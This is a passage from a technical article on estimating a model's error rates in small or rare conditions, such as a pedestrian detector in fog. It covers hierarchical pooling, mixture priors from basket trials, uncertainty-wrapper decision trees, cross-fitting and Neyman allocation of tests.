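Whether fog and dawn interact also depends on the scale. Adding their effects to the miss rate, instead of to its log-odds, gives a predicted rate of 1.0% + 2.0% − 0.5% = 2.5% at foggy dawn. A true rate of 3.9% would imply an interaction on this scale but not on the log-odds scale.

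Narrow groups can differ widely even when interactions are rare. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) evaluated predictions of hospital deaths in 30 combinations of ethnicity, gender and insurance. The model predicted between 33% and 100% of the deaths, depending on the group. Chance could account for part of this range, because some groups were very small and one large group included only five deaths. Separate effects of ethnicity, gender and insurance could also account for part of it.

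### Structured regression for small groups of people

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to groups defined by race, age and gender. Its regression has an effect for each race, age band and gender, a separate term for each combination, and optional features such as a group's average number of diagnoses. The paper fits the regression with the *lasso*, a method that shrinks effects and can set some to exactly zero.

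They tested it on a model that predicts whether diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They used 73,988 hospital admissions as the true population and repeatedly drew samples of 5,000. Nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 patients in a sample, and one had only six. They compared the regression with four alternatives:

- separate estimates for each group;
- a Bayesian method that models the predictor's scores;
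- the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks all groups toward a common mean by the same proportion;
- empirical Bayes.

Structured regression, James–Stein and empirical Bayes were much more accurate than the other two methods, especially in groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression tended to be best in these small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in larger ones. The regression's confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower than those from separate estimates and still contained the true value about as often as they should. The intervals from the score-based method were narrower still but missed the true value too often.

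The small advantage over empirical Bayes is weak evidence for adjusting by factor. However, Herlihy and colleagues found no detectable differences between groups on three of the six performance measures, so there was little variation for the factors to explain. They attribute the lack of detectable differences to small samples and do not conclude that the model performed equally well for every group. One of the three measures was the false-negative rate, the closest equivalent to a pedestrian detector's miss rate. Weather may well affect a camera more than these factors affected the hospital model.

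They also used *goodness-of-fit tests*, which check whether adding terms to the regression explains significantly more of the variation. Their data on five commercial speech-recognition systems came from 4,282 recordings of 105 speakers. When they treated every recording as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. When they averaged over each speaker's recordings, separate effects of race and gender were enough. Treating repeated recordings of one person as independent can therefore produce an apparent interaction, and the same could happen with many images from one foggy street.

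The tests can also mislead when the data are independent. In simulated data, they detected an interaction between age and race that the researchers had built in. But they also detected a strong interaction when the outcome depended only on the number of diagnoses, probably because the regression used each group's average number of diagnoses in the sample, which can be far from the true average in a small group.

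### Later methods for related groups

Khodak and colleagues replaced the lasso with normal distributions for the effects. In their model, all groups share one effect, groups with the same age or sex share another, and each group also has its own effect. The method estimates the size of each kind of effect by minimising an estimate of the total error.

The method was significantly more accurate than structured regression on the diabetes data and on a language model's predictions of people's incomes, with the largest gains in small groups. On speech recognition, it did about as well as a version of James–Stein. The comparison left out groups with fewer than 40 records in the full data, so it doesn't show how well the method works for the rarest groups.

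In another experiment with census data, most of the improvement came from the overall effect and the effects of single attributes. Adding effects for pairs of attributes made the estimates slightly worse. This supports shrinking interactions strongly on average, but the average over many groups can improve even if the estimate gets worse for a group where two factors compound each other.

Khodak and colleagues also shared results between organisations that use the same model. With census data from 50 states and territories, sharing typically halved the error of separate estimates and helped in all but two cases. An operator could likewise supplement its own fog results with those from other operators of the same detector. Assuming that error rates in fog are similar across operators is easier to defend than assuming that they are similar in fog and clear weather.

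Kawano and colleagues (2026) give task types from the same benchmark a shared effect. With their best predictor of difficulty, this reduced the typical error only from 6.1 to 5.9 percentage points. In a second study, they estimated users' satisfaction with 21 language models in three types of conversation. The shared effects helped when the only predictor was another language model's rating, but once the researchers added features of the conversations, the estimates were more accurate without them.

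*MESD* (2026), which measures how stable a model's explanations are in different groups, uses a simpler adjustment. It shrinks each small group's score toward the average for cases with the same correct label rather than the overall average. An assessor could likewise shrink a foggy cell's error rate toward the average for all foggy cells.

### Heavy tails and mixture priors

The assessor can also choose a prior that allows a few cells to be very different. A normal prior makes extreme cells very unlikely, so it pulls their estimates strongly toward the centre. A *heavy-tailed* prior, such as the Cauchy, pulls them much less, so when a cell's data clearly show that it is different, its estimate stays closer to those data. For the 5 people found out of 22 (23%), a normal prior centred on the overall recall, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in log-odds, gives a best estimate of 41%, while a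 Cauchy prior with the same centre and scale gives 28%.

Medical researchers have a more explicit method for *basket trials*, which test one treatment in several diseases at once. Schmitt and Baumann (2024), in *Systematic comparison of Bayesian basket trial designs with unequal sample sizes*, describe a design that Neuenschwander and colleagues proposed in 2016. Each disease group belongs to the common distribution with probability q and has its own separate prior with probability 1 − q. The researchers choose q before the trial, and the data then update it:

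updated q = q × L₁ / [q × L₁ + (1 − q) × L₂],

where L₁ is the probability of the group's results under the common distribution and L₂ is their probability under the separate prior.

For fog at dawn or dusk, we use the earlier prior worth 50 demands as the common distribution and a uniform distribution as the separate prior. The chance of exactly 5 successes in 22 is 0.05% under the common distribution and 4.3% under the separate prior. If q starts at 50%, this result lowers it to about 1%, and the model then borrows almost nothing. The table compares this case with the running example's fog cell, where the common distribution is Beta(2, 198).

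| Prior | Estimated recall after 5 of 22 found | Upper 95% bound on miss rate after 0 of 50 missed |
|---|---|---|
| Separate (uniform) | 25% | 5.7% |
| Common distribution | 52% | 1.9% |
| Mixture, q = 50% | 25% | 2.0% |

The mixture almost completely corrects the first estimate but hardly changes the second. A uniform prior has a mean miss rate of 50%, so 50 successes are strong evidence against it and raise q from 50% to 97%. A separate prior with a mean miss rate of 5% would be more realistic for a hard condition and would raise the bound to 2.7%.

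The assessor can also start with a lower q for fog. *Robust Bayesian hierarchical models for basket trials* (2025) suggests setting this probability for each group from past data or practitioners' advice. With q = 10% and a uniform separate prior, the bound for fog would be 3.0%. When a cell has no failures, the protection therefore comes mostly from the assessor's prior assumptions.

Schmitt and Baumann also tested limits on borrowing, in simulated trials with 100 patients in five groups of unequal size. They found that such limits were decisive in keeping results reliable when group sizes differed. One rule lets a small group borrow at most its own number of patients from each larger group. Under this rule, the fog cell, with 50 demands, could borrow at most 50 from each of the other three cells, so the 7,000 clear-day demands could not overwhelm its own data. But with 14 other cells, it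 could still borrow up to 700 demands, 14 times its own number.

### Checking the model's predictions

In a *posterior predictive check*, the assessor simulates new results from the fitted model and compares them with the real ones. If the prior counts as much as 50 demands, the chance of finding at most 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk is about 0.07%. If it counts as much as 10, the chance is 1.5%. Either probability should make the assessor doubt that this cell belongs with the others.

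These figures are predictions for the cell made without using its own results. If the assessor first updates the stronger prior with the 5 successes and 17 misses, the chance of a result this poor rises from 1 in 1,500 to about 1 in 90. The check is therefore more sensitive when the assessor predicts the cell using only the others.

No such check can show that a cell without misses has a higher miss rate than the model predicts. Under Beta(2, 198), the chance of no misses in 50 fog demands is 64%, so the result looks ordinary. The check would give the same 64% if the true miss rate were 5% and the detector had avoided misses by chance.

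*Cross-validation* compares models by how well they predict results left out of the fit. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) fitted separate and hierarchical models to results on five tasks and used cross-validation to choose a hierarchical one. Kawano and colleagues developed a version for choosing between separate and pooled estimates. It divides the sample into parts, predicts each part from the rest, and corrects for that part's random error. In their satisfaction study, the corrected version estimated the chosen method's error to within about 7% on average, while the uncorrected version overstated it fourfold.

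Cross-validation can catch a model that predicts badly overall, but a good average score can hide a bad estimate for one rare condition. It also fails for a cell with no misses, such as fog. Every held-out part of that cell has a miss rate of zero, so the model with the estimate closest to zero scores best.

### Requiring fog to be no better than clear weather

An assessor who is sure that fog is at least as hard as clear daylight can rule out any miss rate for fog below the clear-day rate. Suppose the clear-day rate is known to be 0.5%. With the Beta(2, 198) prior, the estimate for fog then rises from 0.8% to 1.1%, and its upper bound from 1.9% to 2.1%. If the assessor also assumes fog is at least as hard as rain, which has a miss rate of 2.0%, the estimate rises to 2.5% and the bound to 3.4%.

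These constraints prevent a short run of luck from making fog look easier than clear weather. They help little if fog is far worse than every other condition, because they set only a minimum for fog's error rate.

The assumed order can also be wrong. In Herd and colleagues' data, the detector found 65.0% of people in clear daylight and 65.4% in all other conditions combined. So clear daylight was not the easiest condition for this detector, perhaps because more of the people in those scenes were distant or partly hidden. The assessor should impose an order only when comparing otherwise similar scenes.

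### Reporting the estimate with and without pooling

The simplest safeguard is to report each cell's own interval next to the pooled estimate. *meval* (2025), a statistical toolbox for comparing a model's performance across groups, already gives a confidence interval for every group. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) calculates separate Wilson intervals and applies a Bonferroni correction when it tests for differences.

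A non-significant difference between conditions does not justify pooling their data. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a "no-power zone" in which a group has too little data to reveal a disparity. Fog, with only 50 demands, is in a similar position.

For fog at dawn or dusk, the report would show the pooled estimate of 52% next to the unpooled interval of 8% to 45%, so the reader would see that the two conflict. For fog in the running example, it would show the pooled bound of 1.9% next to the unpooled bound of 5.8%. If the operator's limit were 3%, fog would pass only with pooling, so the decision would depend on whether the operator accepts that fog resembles the other conditions.

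## Where to draw the boundaries and where to test next

An assessor who reports fog's miss rate with and without pooling assumes that fog is the right condition to report. The assessor can define conditions in advance from engineering knowledge, or use an algorithm to define them around the failures it finds.

### Boundaries fixed in advance

Wiesbrock and Herd et al. both fix their cells before testing. Wiesbrock derives his from an *ontology*, a formal description of the objects in the ODD and their properties. For a railway, it includes track curvature and the distance to each signal, divided into ranges.

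Such cells are easy to act on. For example, an operator can suspend a service in fog. The assessor can often use weather records or timetables to find how common each cell is. The cells also don't depend on the test results, so the binomial interval for each one is valid.

But engineers may choose features that explain few of the failures, as weather and time of day probably did for Herd and colleagues' detector. An algorithm can search for features that explain more of them, although it needs many failures to learn from and can only use features that someone recorded.

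### The uncertainty wrapper

Kläs and Sembach (2019), in *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models*, introduced a method that learns its boundaries. An *uncertainty wrapper* is a separate program around a model that attaches an upper bound on the probability of error to each output. It works in five steps:

1. Engineers list *quality factors* that could affect the model, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens.
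2. An algorithm builds a decision tree from training data, splitting the cases by one factor at a time. The final groups, or *leaves*, are the cells.
3. The developers sort a second set of data, the calibration cases, into the leaves. They merge any leaf that has too few.
4. Each remaining leaf gets an upper confidence bound calculated from its calibration failures.
5. In use, the wrapper measures the factors, finds the matching leaf and reports its bound. A separate check, for example of the vehicle's location, estimates whether the model is outside its ODD.

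The tree usually splits where this most reduces the *Gini impurity*, which is 2θ(1 − θ) for a cell with error rate θ. This is twice the variance within the cell, so the best split is the one with the most variance between cells. In the running example, the first split would separate clear day from everything else. Separating fog from the rest would produce about 1/75 as much variance between cells, because fog is rare and had no misses.

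The minimum leaf size would also prevent a separate leaf for fog, because wrappers often require 200 calibration cases per leaf and fog has 50. If the tree put fog in a leaf with rain, the leaf would have 19 misses in 1,000 demands and an upper 95% bound of 2.8%, compared with 5.8% for fog alone. Pooling would therefore make fog look safer, and the wrapper's output wouldn't show that almost all the evidence came from rain.

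### Jumps at the boundaries

Every case in a leaf gets the same bound, so a tiny change in one factor can change the bound a lot. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) shows a simplified tree for pedestrian detection. The estimated error rate is 6% up to 11.5 metres and 21% from there to 15.5 metres. Beyond that it is 39% or 74%, depending on how visible the pedestrian is. If a pedestrian steps back from 15.4 to 15.6 metres, the estimate rises from 21% to at least 39%, though the image hardly changes.

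The estimates are still correct as averages over each leaf, but engineers would expect the error rate to rise gradually with distance. Gerber and colleagues tried three ways to smooth the estimates. A *random forest* averages many trees with different boundaries. *Fuzzy* and *soft* trees let a case near a boundary belong partly to the leaves on both sides.

They tested these methods on simulated images of pedestrians within 25 metres, using about 400,000 cases each for calibration and evaluation. They measured performance with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the estimated probability of error and the outcome, where lower is better. Using the average error rate as the estimate for every pedestrian would score 0.203. Two parts of the score depend on the method. Unspecificity is the variation in outcomes among cases with the same estimate, and unreliability is the mismatch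 between the estimates and the observed error rates.

| Method | Brier score | Unspecificity | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single decision tree | 0.122 | 0.121 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.006 | 0.113 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.013 | 0.123 |
| Fuzzy forest | 0.138 | 0.004 | 0.134 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.162 |
| Several soft trees | 0.163 | 0.000 | 0.163 |

Gerber and colleagues conclude that smoothing makes the estimates much less reliable and often overconfident. Their calculation probably exaggerates this effect. A soft tree gives almost every pedestrian a slightly different estimate, so grouping pedestrians by identical estimates would leave most groups with only one member and an observed error rate of either 0% or 100%. Even a perfectly calibrated estimate of 10% would then look wrong, and unspecificity would fall to almost zero, as it does in the table.

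The total Brier score doesn't have this problem. By that measure, the forest is slightly better than the single tree, and the fuzzy and soft methods are worse. A single tree is also easier to check, because each bound comes from one count of failures in one group of cases.

### Newer wrappers

In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) extended the method to a series of images of the same traffic sign. Their system takes a majority vote over the predictions for the images so far, and the tree can split on how well the individual predictions agree. The Brier score fell from 0.066 to 0.036, and the vote alone accounted for roughly half of the improvement.

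They allowed trees up to eight levels deep, required 200 calibration cases per leaf and calculated bounds at 99.9% confidence. If the cases are independent, a leaf with 200 cases and no failures has an upper bound of 3.4% on its failure rate. But each original image series supplied 280 calibration images, made by adding different artificial weather to the same pictures. A leaf could therefore reach the minimum with images of a single sign, and its upper bound would then be far too low for 99.9% confidence.

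*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose errors are much rarer. It identifies types of blood cell, and its error rate for lymphocytes is about 0.5%, close to the pedestrian detector's miss rate. The wrapper still separated easy cells from hard ones, but it was calibrated on 2.3 million cells. The cells came from only 33 donors, so they too were far from independent.

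Researchers are still looking for better ways to handle cases near a boundary. *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones* (2026) marks them as undecided, but none of its methods made the share of undecided cases match the share of unavoidable errors. Fraunhofer IESE's *UncertAInty* project in Germany is helping develop an international specification for measuring uncertainty in AI systems.

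### Why the same failures can't do both jobs

A wrapper needs separate calibration data because a cell chosen for its many failures will usually look worse than it is. In the earlier example, 100 cells each have 100 demands and a true error rate of 1%. The worst cell will have about 4.2 failures on average, so reporting its observed rate would overstate the true rate about fourfold. In a new test of the same cell, the expected rate would be 1%.

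The opposite mistake is more dangerous. About 37 of the 100 cells will have no failures. If an algorithm merges them into one "safe" region, it will have 3,700 demands without a failure and an apparent upper bound of 0.08% on its error rate. The true rate is still 1%, and another 3,700 demands would produce about 37 failures.

The simplest protection is to draw the boundaries with one part of the data and estimate the rates with another. The two parts are independent only if related cases stay together, so Gerber and colleagues kept each simulated driving sequence in one part, and Jöckel and colleagues did the same with each donor's data.

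Splitting the data is expensive when failures are rare. With 84 misses, an even split leaves about 42 for drawing the boundaries and 42 for estimating the rates. *Cross-fitting* makes better use of them:

1. Divide the data into, say, five parts.
2. Set one part aside and draw the boundaries using the other four.
3. Sort the demands in the part set aside into those cells and count the failures.
4. Repeat this for each part and combine the counts for corresponding cells, such as the highest-risk cell from each round.

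Each round uses about 67 misses to draw the boundaries, and all 84 eventually contribute to the estimates. But the five rounds may produce five different sets of boundaries, in which case the combined rate is an average over the cells this procedure chooses rather than the rate for one particular cell. For a safety claim about a named cell, it is clearer to use separate data for drawing the boundaries and estimating the rate.

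Boundaries based on engineering knowledge need the same protection if the assessor adjusts them after looking at the failures. For example, moving the limit between mist and fog so that two misses count as mist would lower the estimated error rate for the fog cell, even though the model had not improved.

### Testing whether two cells can be merged

An assessor may want to merge two cells that seem to have the same error rate. Suppose the cells have n₁ and n₂ demands, with x failures between them. If their rates are equal and failures are rare, each failure falls in the first cell with probability n₁/(n₁ + n₂), so the number in that cell follows a binomial distribution with x trials. The assessor can use this distribution to calculate how surprising the observed split is.

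Fog and rain together had 19 misses in 1,000 demands, all in rain. Fog accounted for 5% of the demands, so if the miss rate were the same in both conditions, the chance that none of the 19 misses would be in fog is 0.95^19, or 38%. These results therefore give no evidence of a difference between the two miss rates.

However, a test of 50 demands in fog would probably not detect a large difference from rain. Given the rain results, the detector would have to miss at least four of the 50 for its miss rate in fog to be significantly higher than in rain at the 5% level. If its true miss rate in fog were 6%, three times the observed rate in rain, it would miss four or more only 35% of the time. If the true rate were 4%, twice the observed rate in rain, it would do so 14% of the time.

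It is more useful to ask how different the two rates could be. By the same binomial calculation, the 95% upper limit for fog's share of the misses is 14.6%, which corresponds to a miss rate in fog 3.2 times as high as in rain. The assessor can justify using one rate for both only if a difference that large wouldn't matter, or if there is other evidence that fog and rain are alike. Merging fog and rain is harmless if the assessor makes claims only about the merged condition, but harmful if the assessor uses the merged rate to decide whether to run the service in fog.

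### Allocating tests for the overall rate

Once the cells are fixed, the tester has to decide how many further tests to run in each. For the overall rate, the stratified estimate has variance

Σ p_k² θ_k(1 − θ_k)/n_k.

One more test in cell k reduces this by about p_k² θ_k(1 − θ_k)/n_k². The best allocation makes that reduction equal in every cell, since otherwise moving a test to another cell would help. The number of tests should therefore be proportional to

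p_k √(θ_k(1 − θ_k)).

This rule is called *Neyman allocation*. Applying it to the observed rates would give fog no tests, because fog's observed rate is zero. The tester needs a plausible planning rate instead. The table uses 2% for fog, the same as for rain.

| Cell | Tests so far | p_k √(θ_k(1 − θ_k)) | Best split of a new test of 1,000 | Best use of 1,000 further tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,000 | 0.0494 | 563 | 0 |
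| Clear night | 2,000 | 0.0243 | 277 | 538 |
| Rain | 950 | 0.0133 | 152 | 439 |
| Fog | 50 | 0.0007 | 8 | 23 |

The last column accounts for the existing tests. Clear day already has more than its ideal share, so it gets none of the next 1,000. Fog gets only 23, and even with a planning rate of 5.8%, its share of a new test would be at most 13 in 1,000. For a new test, this allocation gives a standard error about 4% lower than one proportional to the operational profile.

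### Allocating tests for a claim about fog

To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate in fog alone is at most 1%, the tester needs about 3/0.01 = 300 fog demands without a miss. The 50 existing ones can count toward this total if the detector hasn't changed and the assessor would have chosen fog regardless of its results so far. The tester would then need 250 more, compared with the 23 that fog would get if the goal were to estimate the overall rate. Collecting 300 fog demands from ordinary driving would take about 60,000 demands in all.

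The detector also has to be much better than the target to have a good chance of passing. It would get through 300 demands without a miss only 22% of the time if its true miss rate were 0.5%, and 74% of the time if it were 0.1%. A plan that allows one miss needs about 473 demands, but the tester has to choose it before starting. Extending the test only after a miss would raise the chance of wrongly accepting the detector above 5%.

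The two aims nearly coincide in the coastal town, where fog makes up 20% of demands. With the same planning rates, Neyman allocation would put 276 of every 1,000 new tests in fog, almost enough to support the 1% claim.

### Reweighting the oversampled cells

Tests concentrated in hard conditions make the pooled estimate too high. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 demands in each of the four cells and finds 5 misses on clear days, 15 on clear nights, 20 in rain and 50 in fog. The pooled miss rate is 90/4,000, or 2.25%. Weighting each cell by the operational profile gives

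0.70 × 0.5% + 0.20 × 1.5% + 0.095 × 2.0% + 0.005 × 5.0% = 0.87%.

In this calculation, each clear-day miss counts 140 times as much as a fog miss. The five clear-day misses make up 40% of the total, so one more or one fewer would change it noticeably. Sampling this way gives the tester a good estimate in fog but makes the overall rate less precise. Its standard error is 0.18 percentage points, compared with 0.15 for 4,000 demands drawn in proportion to the profile.

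*Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) reports the same bias in tests of audio classifiers, where the measured accuracy depended strongly on how the testers chose which recordings to label. Methods that estimated the missing weights from the data varied in how well they corrected the bias. Named cells avoid that difficulty because the tester knows how many demands came from each. But weighting the cells can't correct a biased choice of demands within a cell, such as testing only the densest fog.

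### Evidence on selecting tests

Neyman allocation depends on error rates that the tester doesn't yet know. Most methods use a prediction instead, such as the model's confidence in each answer. *DeepSample* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2024) compared eight ways to choose 200 test cases for 11 neural networks, repeating each 30 times. Several methods chose inputs that the model seemed likely to get wrong, then weighted the results to correct for this.

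On handwritten digits, random selection found about 15 errors in 200 tests, stratified selection by confidence found 38, and DeepEST, the most targeted method, found 81. But most of the methods estimated accuracy about equally well, and DeepEST was one of the two worst. Stratified selection was the most consistent, though random selection was often among the best three.

The other poor estimator sometimes produced extreme results because of errors the network had made with high confidence. The method rarely selected such cases, so each one it did select got a very large weight. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) found a similar instability and used strata instead, which reduces the influence of a single surprising failure.

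Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella (2026), in *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the comparison with 13 methods and 17 language models that classify computer code. Only some of the earlier findings held up. The model's uncertainty was still a good guide to where the failures were, but accuracy estimates were more robust when they used measures of how unusual an input was. Results varied widely between tasks and models.

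Other recent results are just as mixed. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), allocating human ratings by predicted variance reduced the error for 13 of 19 systems. The change in error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* found that Neyman allocation sometimes did worse than its baseline, while proportional allocation was safer but missed the largest gains. In one comparison in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, adaptive stratified selection had 13% less error than random selection at 200 labels, but 7% more at 400.

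An adaptive method can learn the variances as it goes, but it may stop testing a cell that has had no failures so far. *TS-Neyman* (2026) avoids this by drawing each cell's variance from its posterior distribution before choosing the next test. When a cell's variance is still very uncertain, as with fog, the drawn value will sometimes be high, and the cell will get more tests.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for such evaluations, notes that a poor prediction makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as the tester records each case's chance of selection. A tester with no reliable prediction loses little by using the operational profile to estimate an overall rate, but targeted selection is clearly better for finding failures to fix.

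### Simulated and synthetic fog

Fog is hard to find on the road but easy to produce in a simulator, where an algorithm can also use earlier results to choose each new test. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) tested a neural network that detects runways this way in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They described each landing approach by its angle and its distance from the runway. Their algorithm fits a smooth surface to the failures found so far and chooses new tests where the surface is most uncertain, along the predicted edge of a failing region, or inside that region. It then weights the predicted failures by how common each approach is in operation.

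The method needed far fewer tests than random sampling to give an accurate estimate. However, the estimate comes from the fitted surface, so it could miss a small failing region between the tested points. This risk is greater for a street scene, which takes many more than two numbers to describe.

Testers can also train a program to generate data similar to what they have. Van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023), in *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, trained a generator on a whole test set and used it to create extra records for small groups, such as older Black people in census data. Their estimates for small groups were more accurate than those from the real test records alone. The generator applies patterns from the larger groups to the small ones, so this is another way of sharing data between cells. The researchers tested the method mainly on tables of data rather than images,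 and acknowledge that an imperfect generator can add errors.

If the detector misses nothing in 50 fog images, a generator trained on those images has no example of what makes the detector fail in fog. Testing on 10,000 generated images could make the binomial interval very narrow, but the interval would apply only to the kind of fog the generator produces. Van Breugel and colleagues train several generators and widen the interval according to how much they disagree. However, the generators all learn from the same data, so they could all leave out the same kind of fog.

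A physical simulator adds information, because its designers know how fog scatters light. But it may misrepresent details that matter to the detector, such as headlight glare or water on the lens. Suppose the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in simulated fog. The 50 real demands without a miss are consistent with that figure, but also with a real miss rate of 5%. Checking in real fog that the miss rate is below 1% would take about 300 real demands, as many as it would take without the simulator.

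The tester could instead check the simulator in rain, where real data are plentiful. If the real miss rate in rain were twice the simulated one, the tester could double the simulated rate for fog too. This assumes that the simulator is wrong by the same factor in both conditions, which needs justification. Using simulated fog to decide which real tests to run is easier to defend. If the detector misses a simulated pedestrian in dark clothing beyond the range of the headlights, the tester can stage that scene on a foggy test track and check whether the detector fails there too.
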